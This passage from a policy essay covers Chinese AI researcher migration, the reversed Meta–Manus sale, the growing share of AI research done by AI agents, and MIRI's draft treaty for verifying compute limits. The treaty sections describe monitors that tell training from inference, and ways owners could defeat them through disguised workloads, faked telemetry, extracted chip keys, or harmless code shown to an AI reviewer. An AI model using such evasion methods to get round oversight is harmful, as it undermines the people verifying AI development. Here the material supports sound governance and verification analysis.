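Most Chinese AI researchers who come to work in the United States seem to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) tracked 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones.

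The Hoover Institution update appears to contradict this, because 70.3% of the DeepSeek researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China. But a list of a Chinese company's authors will include many people who returned to China and few who stayed abroad, so it cannot show how often American-trained researchers leave. The Carnegie sample is better for that, although it covers only people who had already succeeded in the United States.

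A few returnees can still matter a great deal. Two of the ten founded companies, and two more took senior AI jobs at large Chinese technology firms. One of the two founders, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University.

### How quickly a new company can catch up

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic started. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which had the largest training run with a public estimate. By March 2026 xAI had a score of 1,495 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic, the leader at the time, at 1,503.

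On this kind of scale, the chance that a voter prefers the model that is *d* points ahead is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

An eight-point lead means voters would choose Anthropic's model about 51% of the time. A model from DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, scored 1,424, so voters would choose Anthropic's model over it about 61% of the time. Arena measures only which answers people like.

xAI began with people who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it could buy as many chips as it could pay for. Its progress shows that experienced staff, money and chips are together enough to reach the leading group in under three years. DeepSeek came fairly close with a mostly home-trained team and less hardware, though it may also have learned from American models' outputs. Neither company's history suggests that unpublished know-how can hold back a rich newcomer for a decade. It may well explain why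 the newcomers needed years rather than months.

### Visas and prosecutions

The United States could try to stop rivals from learning by admitting fewer of their students. From 2018 it restricted some Chinese student visas and considered a complete ban, and applicants faced long delays. Sheehan and Zhuang recount that prosecutors also brought prominent cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the government.

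The drawbacks of this approach are easier to see than the benefits. If the United States had turned away all 100 researchers in the Carnegie sample, it would have prevented the ten who later went to China, including Yang, from gaining experience in America. But it would also have lost the 87 who stayed, many of whom might have worked for Chinese laboratories instead.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. It fell by 80% in the last year, which accounts for about half of the total drop. These figures cover all nationalities, and visa policy is only one possible cause. Between 2019 and 2022, Chinese institutions' share of the top researchers at NeurIPS rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%.

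Trade-secret law is a narrower tool. It can punish an employee who takes documents to a competitor, but an engineer who changes jobs still remembers which experiments failed. A government that prosecutes on weak evidence also gives honest researchers a reason to leave.

### China's limits on travel

China has tried to keep its specialists from leaving. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The authorities chose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes rules in force since 15 September that allow the government to bar citizens from leaving if they break technology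 export law. Later that month, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also began to need permission to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA.

These measures restrict the people on the lists, but there is no public count of researchers who would otherwise have left. They may also discourage people from joining the companies concerned. Young engineers who want an international career have a reason to go abroad before they become important enough to need permission. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age (*China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*) that China had done very well at bringing specialists home, but that their returns now looked like "one way journeys". Chinese researchers abroad who are thinking about returning have to take that into account.

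### The Manus sale

China's most visible success was reversing the sale of a whole company. In March 2025, Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent for tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. That summer the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, and in December Meta bought it for $2 billion.

Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January 2026 and stopped two of the founders from leaving the country in March. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the sale. By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August Manus told users it would delete some data created since the purchase as it became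 independent again, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). A person briefed on the April order, quoted in The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, had wrongly thought it was mainly a warning, because a completed deal is so hard to reverse.

Beijing therefore showed that it could exert authority over a company that had moved abroad, at least when its founders were in China. But it could not recover everything, because Meta had already built the technology into some of its products and its engineers had had months to learn how it worked. The sale is also weak evidence about the know-how behind frontier training, because Manus made AI agents.

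The order hurt China's own start-ups. Small (2026) reports in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* that it alarmed founders and investors who had hoped to avoid interference from both governments by moving to Singapore. ChinaTalk explains that, under the registration rules China introduced in October, similar sales would now come under export control wherever the company has its headquarters. Ambitious founders may respond by starting their companies outside China, and Beijing would then lose the technology from the beginning.

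### What secrecy achieves

Companies can withhold knowledge more easily than governments can restrict researchers. Other developers have to rediscover whatever the leading American developers leave out of their papers. This probably slows them down, but Chinese models still trail American ones by only about seven months on average.

Secrecy about methods has drawbacks for the country as a whole. If five American laboratories each test the same 20 ideas and only one idea works, each of them goes through the same 19 failures, while Chinese laboratories that share their methods avoid some of that duplication. Secrecy also leaves university researchers and the public less able to judge how safe the models are. As with weights, keeping a method secret stops working once anyone else publishes it.

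### Would automated research remove the shortage?

AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic rates its research tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large parts of the task under close direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

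OpenAI instead measured its agents' working time, and by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

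The remaining human work limits the overall gain. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

By Amdahl's law, even if AI finished 26% of the work instantly, the same staff would get only about 1.35 times as much done. If it finished 90% instantly, they could do ten times as much, but Anthropic's figure of 90% includes work that people still direct closely, so the real gain must be much smaller. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes so much code at Anthropic that human review has already become the constraint.

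Outside tests support the general trend more than they support the companies' exact figures. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of a published paper. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. But CORE-Bench supplies the paper's code and data, and frontier developers keep theirs private. It therefore shows that agents can help a newcomer use public knowledge, but it is poor evidence that they can rediscover unpublished knowledge. The figures on work inside Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators in, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

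Early signs suggest that agents can replace some of the advice researchers used to get from colleagues. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours. OpenAI says that agents are especially good at fixing problems with its internal systems. A newcomer's agents would not know those systems, but they could help an inexperienced team run its own. Chinese developers already use agents this way, since Anthropic says that Alibaba's copied exchanges with Claude included help with AI research.

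OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Giving 148 researchers $600 of AI a day would cost about $22 million over a year of 250 working days, which a company could afford.

Anthropic's operation is much larger, with about 30,000 agents at work at any time. Running that many at the speed measured for Kimi K3 would take about 9,600 H200s, almost 13 times the computing power a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese customers without a licence. Testing the agents' ideas would take still more chips. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Automated research would therefore make skilled people less of a chokepoint and chips more of one. A rich company with few experts would gain the most, while a Chinese laboratory with good researchers but too few chips would gain less.

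The agents can also spread, and visa rules and travel bans cannot restrict a downloaded model. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if the systems are small enough to run on home computers. If open-weight models continue to trail by three to eight months, anyone with enough hardware will be able to run a research agent as good as today's by mid-2027.

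## What would an enforceable regime require?

Chip controls slow a rival's training, and secrecy about methods slows it a little more, but neither keeps a given level of capability out of reach for long. To do that, a regime would have to control both chips and research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed design, a draft treaty of 15 articles.

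Barnett and the treaty's other drafters work at MIRI and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. Their treaty would therefore halt progress for everyone, perhaps for decades, which is much more than most supporters of nonproliferation want. But it shows what mechanisms a strict regime would need. Barnett later analysed how governments could lose the option of adopting the treaty.

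### The cap on training

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A developer planning to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed the main limit, and many of them had public weights. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they could stop companies from using large data centres to improve them.

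The United States had a much weaker rule. From October 2023 until January 2025, an executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

The operations used in training are easy to count, but they are a poor measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. Small runs can also matter a great deal. Fine-tuning a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters on 6.4 billion tokens, the amount Epoch AI estimates for R1, takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a company could do it without telling anyone.

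### Gathering the chips

Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters above this limit would have to move into monitored buildings.

The limit is 16 chips because that many would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even at an optimistic speed. Larger clusters are both more urgent and easier to find.

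| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding all such clusters | Useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, sting operations |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, buying up chips, watching the black market |

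The methods in the table exist, but governments have not used them together on this scale. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect serious difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100. A government that hid 1,000 smuggled H100s could complete a forbidden training run in less than two weeks.

The memory limit for an unmonitored cluster is 1,280 GB, which is enough to hold DeepSeek V4 Pro but not Kimi K3. The draft lets people run existing models anyway, but the limit would be too high if someone trained a far more dangerous model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

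### Tracking production and location

Inspectors would follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared site. They would start with the makers of high-bandwidth memory and processors, then watch packaging, testing and assembly. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy the chips or the machines that make them.

This is the most practical part of the plan, because so few companies make advanced chips. Barnett considers it much easier than finding chips that have already been sold. It would become harder if more countries built their own factories, and China already has a partly separate supply chain.

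A chip could also help to prove where it is. A server in a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The server measures the delay. Since a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, a chip that answers after *t* milliseconds is at most

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2

kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away, so it could not pass for one in a Singaporean data centre. But this check could not distinguish Singapore from the nearest part of Malaysia, and a slow network can make an honest chip seem further away than it is. Someone who extracted the key could answer from anywhere.

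Barnett wants new chips to stop working unless they can prove their location, because owners could switch off an optional check. For existing chips, Scher and colleagues suggest adding tracking to the firmware (the chip's built-in software) and combining it with security updates so that owners have a reason to install it. They accept that owners could refuse the update and that a capable state could probably defeat the tracking. They cite a 2024 CNAS estimate that robust controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

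Location checks would help BIS catch smugglers, but they cannot show who is renting a chip or what it is doing. The bills in Congress on cloud customers and remote access address who is renting.

### Telling training from inference

The draft allows inference on existing models, so inspectors need to know whether a chip is training a new one. In training, a chip produces an output, works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Inference involves only the first step. The extra steps in training leave traces in a chip's power use, temperature and memory activity.

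Rahman and Tajdari tested whether readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second are enough to reveal AI training. They recorded 1,404 runs, including AI, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine kinds of chip. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. When they disguised the training, accuracy on the hardest unfamiliar cases fell to between 43% and 87%.

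Even at the higher figure, false alarms could overwhelm inspectors. The program caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 monitored chips are secretly being used for training. The program would flag 99 of them and about 3,060 others, so only about 3% of the alarms would be real. Watching for longer would remove some false alarms, but not those from lawful work that always resembles training.

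The readings also pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so the owner may be able to fake them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200, as described in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. From five-second recordings, they told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to their program. Disguised training was harder to detect, but the disguises slowed it by 28% to 69%.

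The researchers tested only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to install the probe. Other researchers are trying to extend the method. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for signs of training in the simulated power use of a whole data centre and estimates what hiding the training would cost the operator. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a chip's power supply to check whether the chip is doing the work its operator declared.

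These experiments show that detection is possible, but it is not yet reliable enough for two rival states to stake their security on it. The draft therefore adds cameras, resident inspectors and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Switching them off would work, but it would also end the lawful use that makes the treaty acceptable.

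### Limits on research

The cap would gradually lose its effect if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less compute. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. It exempts work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify such limits or support them. Several have long histories in other fields:

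- The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- American nuclear regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, though none has ever done so.

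AI systems could also review a laboratory's code and report only suspected violations, so inspectors would not see its trade secrets. But a laboratory could show the reviewer harmless code and run something else. Scher also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

These precedents concern factories, weapons and financial records, which are easier to observe than an idea. Many new training methods also take fewer than eight H100s to develop, so a researcher could work on them without exceeding the treaty's limit of 16. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do the research, because a hidden project would then no longer need many people who might reveal it.

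He expects that a ban would still reduce research, because most researchers obey the law and investors would withdraw. He informally guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

### Inspection and force

The United States and China would lead the treaty's Executive Council, and other countries could join it later. Each member would have a veto. If the council approved a surprise inspection, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

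The veto badly weakens this part of the draft. A surprise inspection needs the consent of every council member, so China and the United States, the two countries most able to run a secret project, could each block inspections of suspected sites at home. Inspectors could still visit declared sites, and each government could use its own spies and satellites.

Members that found a violation could impose sanctions, sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. The treaty would ask the other members not to retaliate. These threats might deter a small country, but they are much less believable against a nuclear power, and a mistaken accusation could start a war. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

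### How governments could lose the option

Barnett identifies 15 developments that could make this kind of regime much harder or impossible to set up. He calls five of them almost impossible to reverse.

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | None |
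| Training limits | None | Training spreads across many small sites; research limits fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or longer reasoning replace large training runs |
| Dangerous models | None | None | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases a model that can survive without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among states, or they go to war | None |

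The ratings are his judgement, but they follow a clear pattern. Governments can replace a broken monitoring system or change their minds about inspections, but they cannot make researchers forget a better algorithm or prove that every copy of a model is gone.

The developments also make each other worse. Untracked chips do little harm while training a dangerous model takes 10,000 of them, but they matter more each time better algorithms reduce that number. Barnett counts even an unreleased model as dangerous if it could automate AI research, because it could help build a more dangerous one.

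He finds no clear warning sign before a point of no return, so he wants governments to act early. His suggestions are milder than the treaty and include tracking chips, limiting chipmaking machines to a few countries, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power from large cloud providers instead of buying hardware.

### Where the controls would stop

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could stop at mild measures. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that real enforcement would require limits on open weights and even on API access to capable models. They ask whether supporters of nonproliferation would also accept government approval of every new model, or restrictions on where AI researchers may travel. If supporters can't name a limit, Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for control to grow as AI improves.

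Falling training costs add another step, because inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, the smallest cluster that can train a dangerous model shrinks by the same factor. Small clusters are more common than large ones. Suppose for illustration that 100 sites have at least 10,000 H100s each, and that halving the minimum size doubles the number of sites. The number to watch after *t* years is then

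*S*(*t*) = 100 × *g*ᵗ

| Years from now | Smallest dangerous cluster if *g* = 3 | Sites to watch | Smallest dangerous cluster if *g* = 6 | Sites to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 H100s | 100 | 10,000 H100s | 100 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 300 | 1,667 | 600 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 900 | 278 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 370 | 2,700 | 46 | 21,600 |
| 4 | 123 | 8,100 | 8 | about 130,000 |

At the faster rate, a single server is enough after four years, and the treaty's limit of 16 chips no longer works. The table leaves out growth in the world's supply of chips, which would add more sites. Real clusters may be more concentrated than this, in which case the number of sites would grow more slowly.

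MIRI answers that limits on research would slow the whole process. If research effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, a *g* of 3 would become about 1.1, and inspectors would have only about 155 sites to watch after four years. But progress might slow less than effort, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas or use AI to do more of the work. If progress only halved, there would be 900 sites, still far fewer than the 8,100 with no slowdown. MIRI's answer is therefore sound as long as governments can enforce the research limits.

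However, the limits are severe. The draft covers teaching, publishing and funding banned research as well as doing it. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher expects that offenders could go to prison and warns that governments could misuse the system for surveillance and political repression.

In the United States, such limits could also face the free-speech objections that Bernstein raised against encryption licences. Scher and colleagues point to a law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, but they note that it is unsettled whether the law is constitutional when applied to private work. The government dropped a 1979 case over an article about the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could rule.

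Kapoor and Narayanan are largely right about a regime that aims at permanent denial. MIRI's draft treaty states its limits but lets officials tighten them, and it already mentions lowering the limit to eight H100s. It also includes much of what the critics predict, from permission for training runs to monitoring of researchers, and suggests that countries outside the treaty could lose API access. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weaker against a policy that aims only to delay. A government that wants to give defenders an extra year to prepare can control large clusters and accept that the controls will lose their effect.

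### What weaker regimes could do

Most governments will consider only narrower measures, which restrain fewer actors.

| Regime | Rival states | Companies | Criminal groups and individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| American limits on American developers | No restraint | Restrains American companies | Can still use foreign open-weight models |
| Allied controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Slow frontier training while the rival depends on imports | Restrain chip sellers, clouds and their large customers | Little effect, since a few chips can run a model |
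| US–China understanding on dangerous open-weight models | Leaves both free to develop models in private | Restrains publishers in both countries | Delays access until a model leaks or another country's publisher catches up |
| MIRI's draft | Restrains both powers if inspections work | Restrains all large developers | Leaves published models in use, but limits large-scale training |

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that including China would gain much more time than tightening American rules.

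Allied chip controls have a precedent in CoCom, a Cold War committee that coordinated Western limits on exports, including semiconductors, to the communist bloc. An AI version would need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies supply the lithography machines, processors and memory. Their governments would have to accept lost sales, and China could respond with its own export controls. The controls would do almost nothing to stop a criminal group using two rented servers.

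An understanding between the United States and China would suit that problem better. The two governments could agree to bar companies from publishing models above a certain level of hacking or biological ability, and each could check by downloading the models published in the other country. Neither would have to stop developing AI or admit foreign inspectors to its military sites. The hard part would be agreeing on the tests, since a level that catches dangerous models might also stop a company from releasing its most popular one.

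### Steps between Washington and Beijing

In 2024, the United States and China agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. Misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was also reportedly on the agenda for the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing.

Scher and colleagues describe how talks could go further in stages. The two countries would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's power grids, hospitals and banks. Next they would set up secure lines between senior AI officials, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems, and give notice of large training runs. They would wait until later to negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them.

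The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened. Advance notice of a large training run could keep one side from mistaking it for preparation for an attack, and a secure line would let officials warn each other about a stolen model. But neither measure would stop a company from training or publishing a model.

For the later stages, Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Those inspectors could count missiles, but AI inspectors would also have to determine what thousands of identical chips were doing. Barnett thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections, but might if they came to believe inspections were the only way to avoid a catastrophic race.
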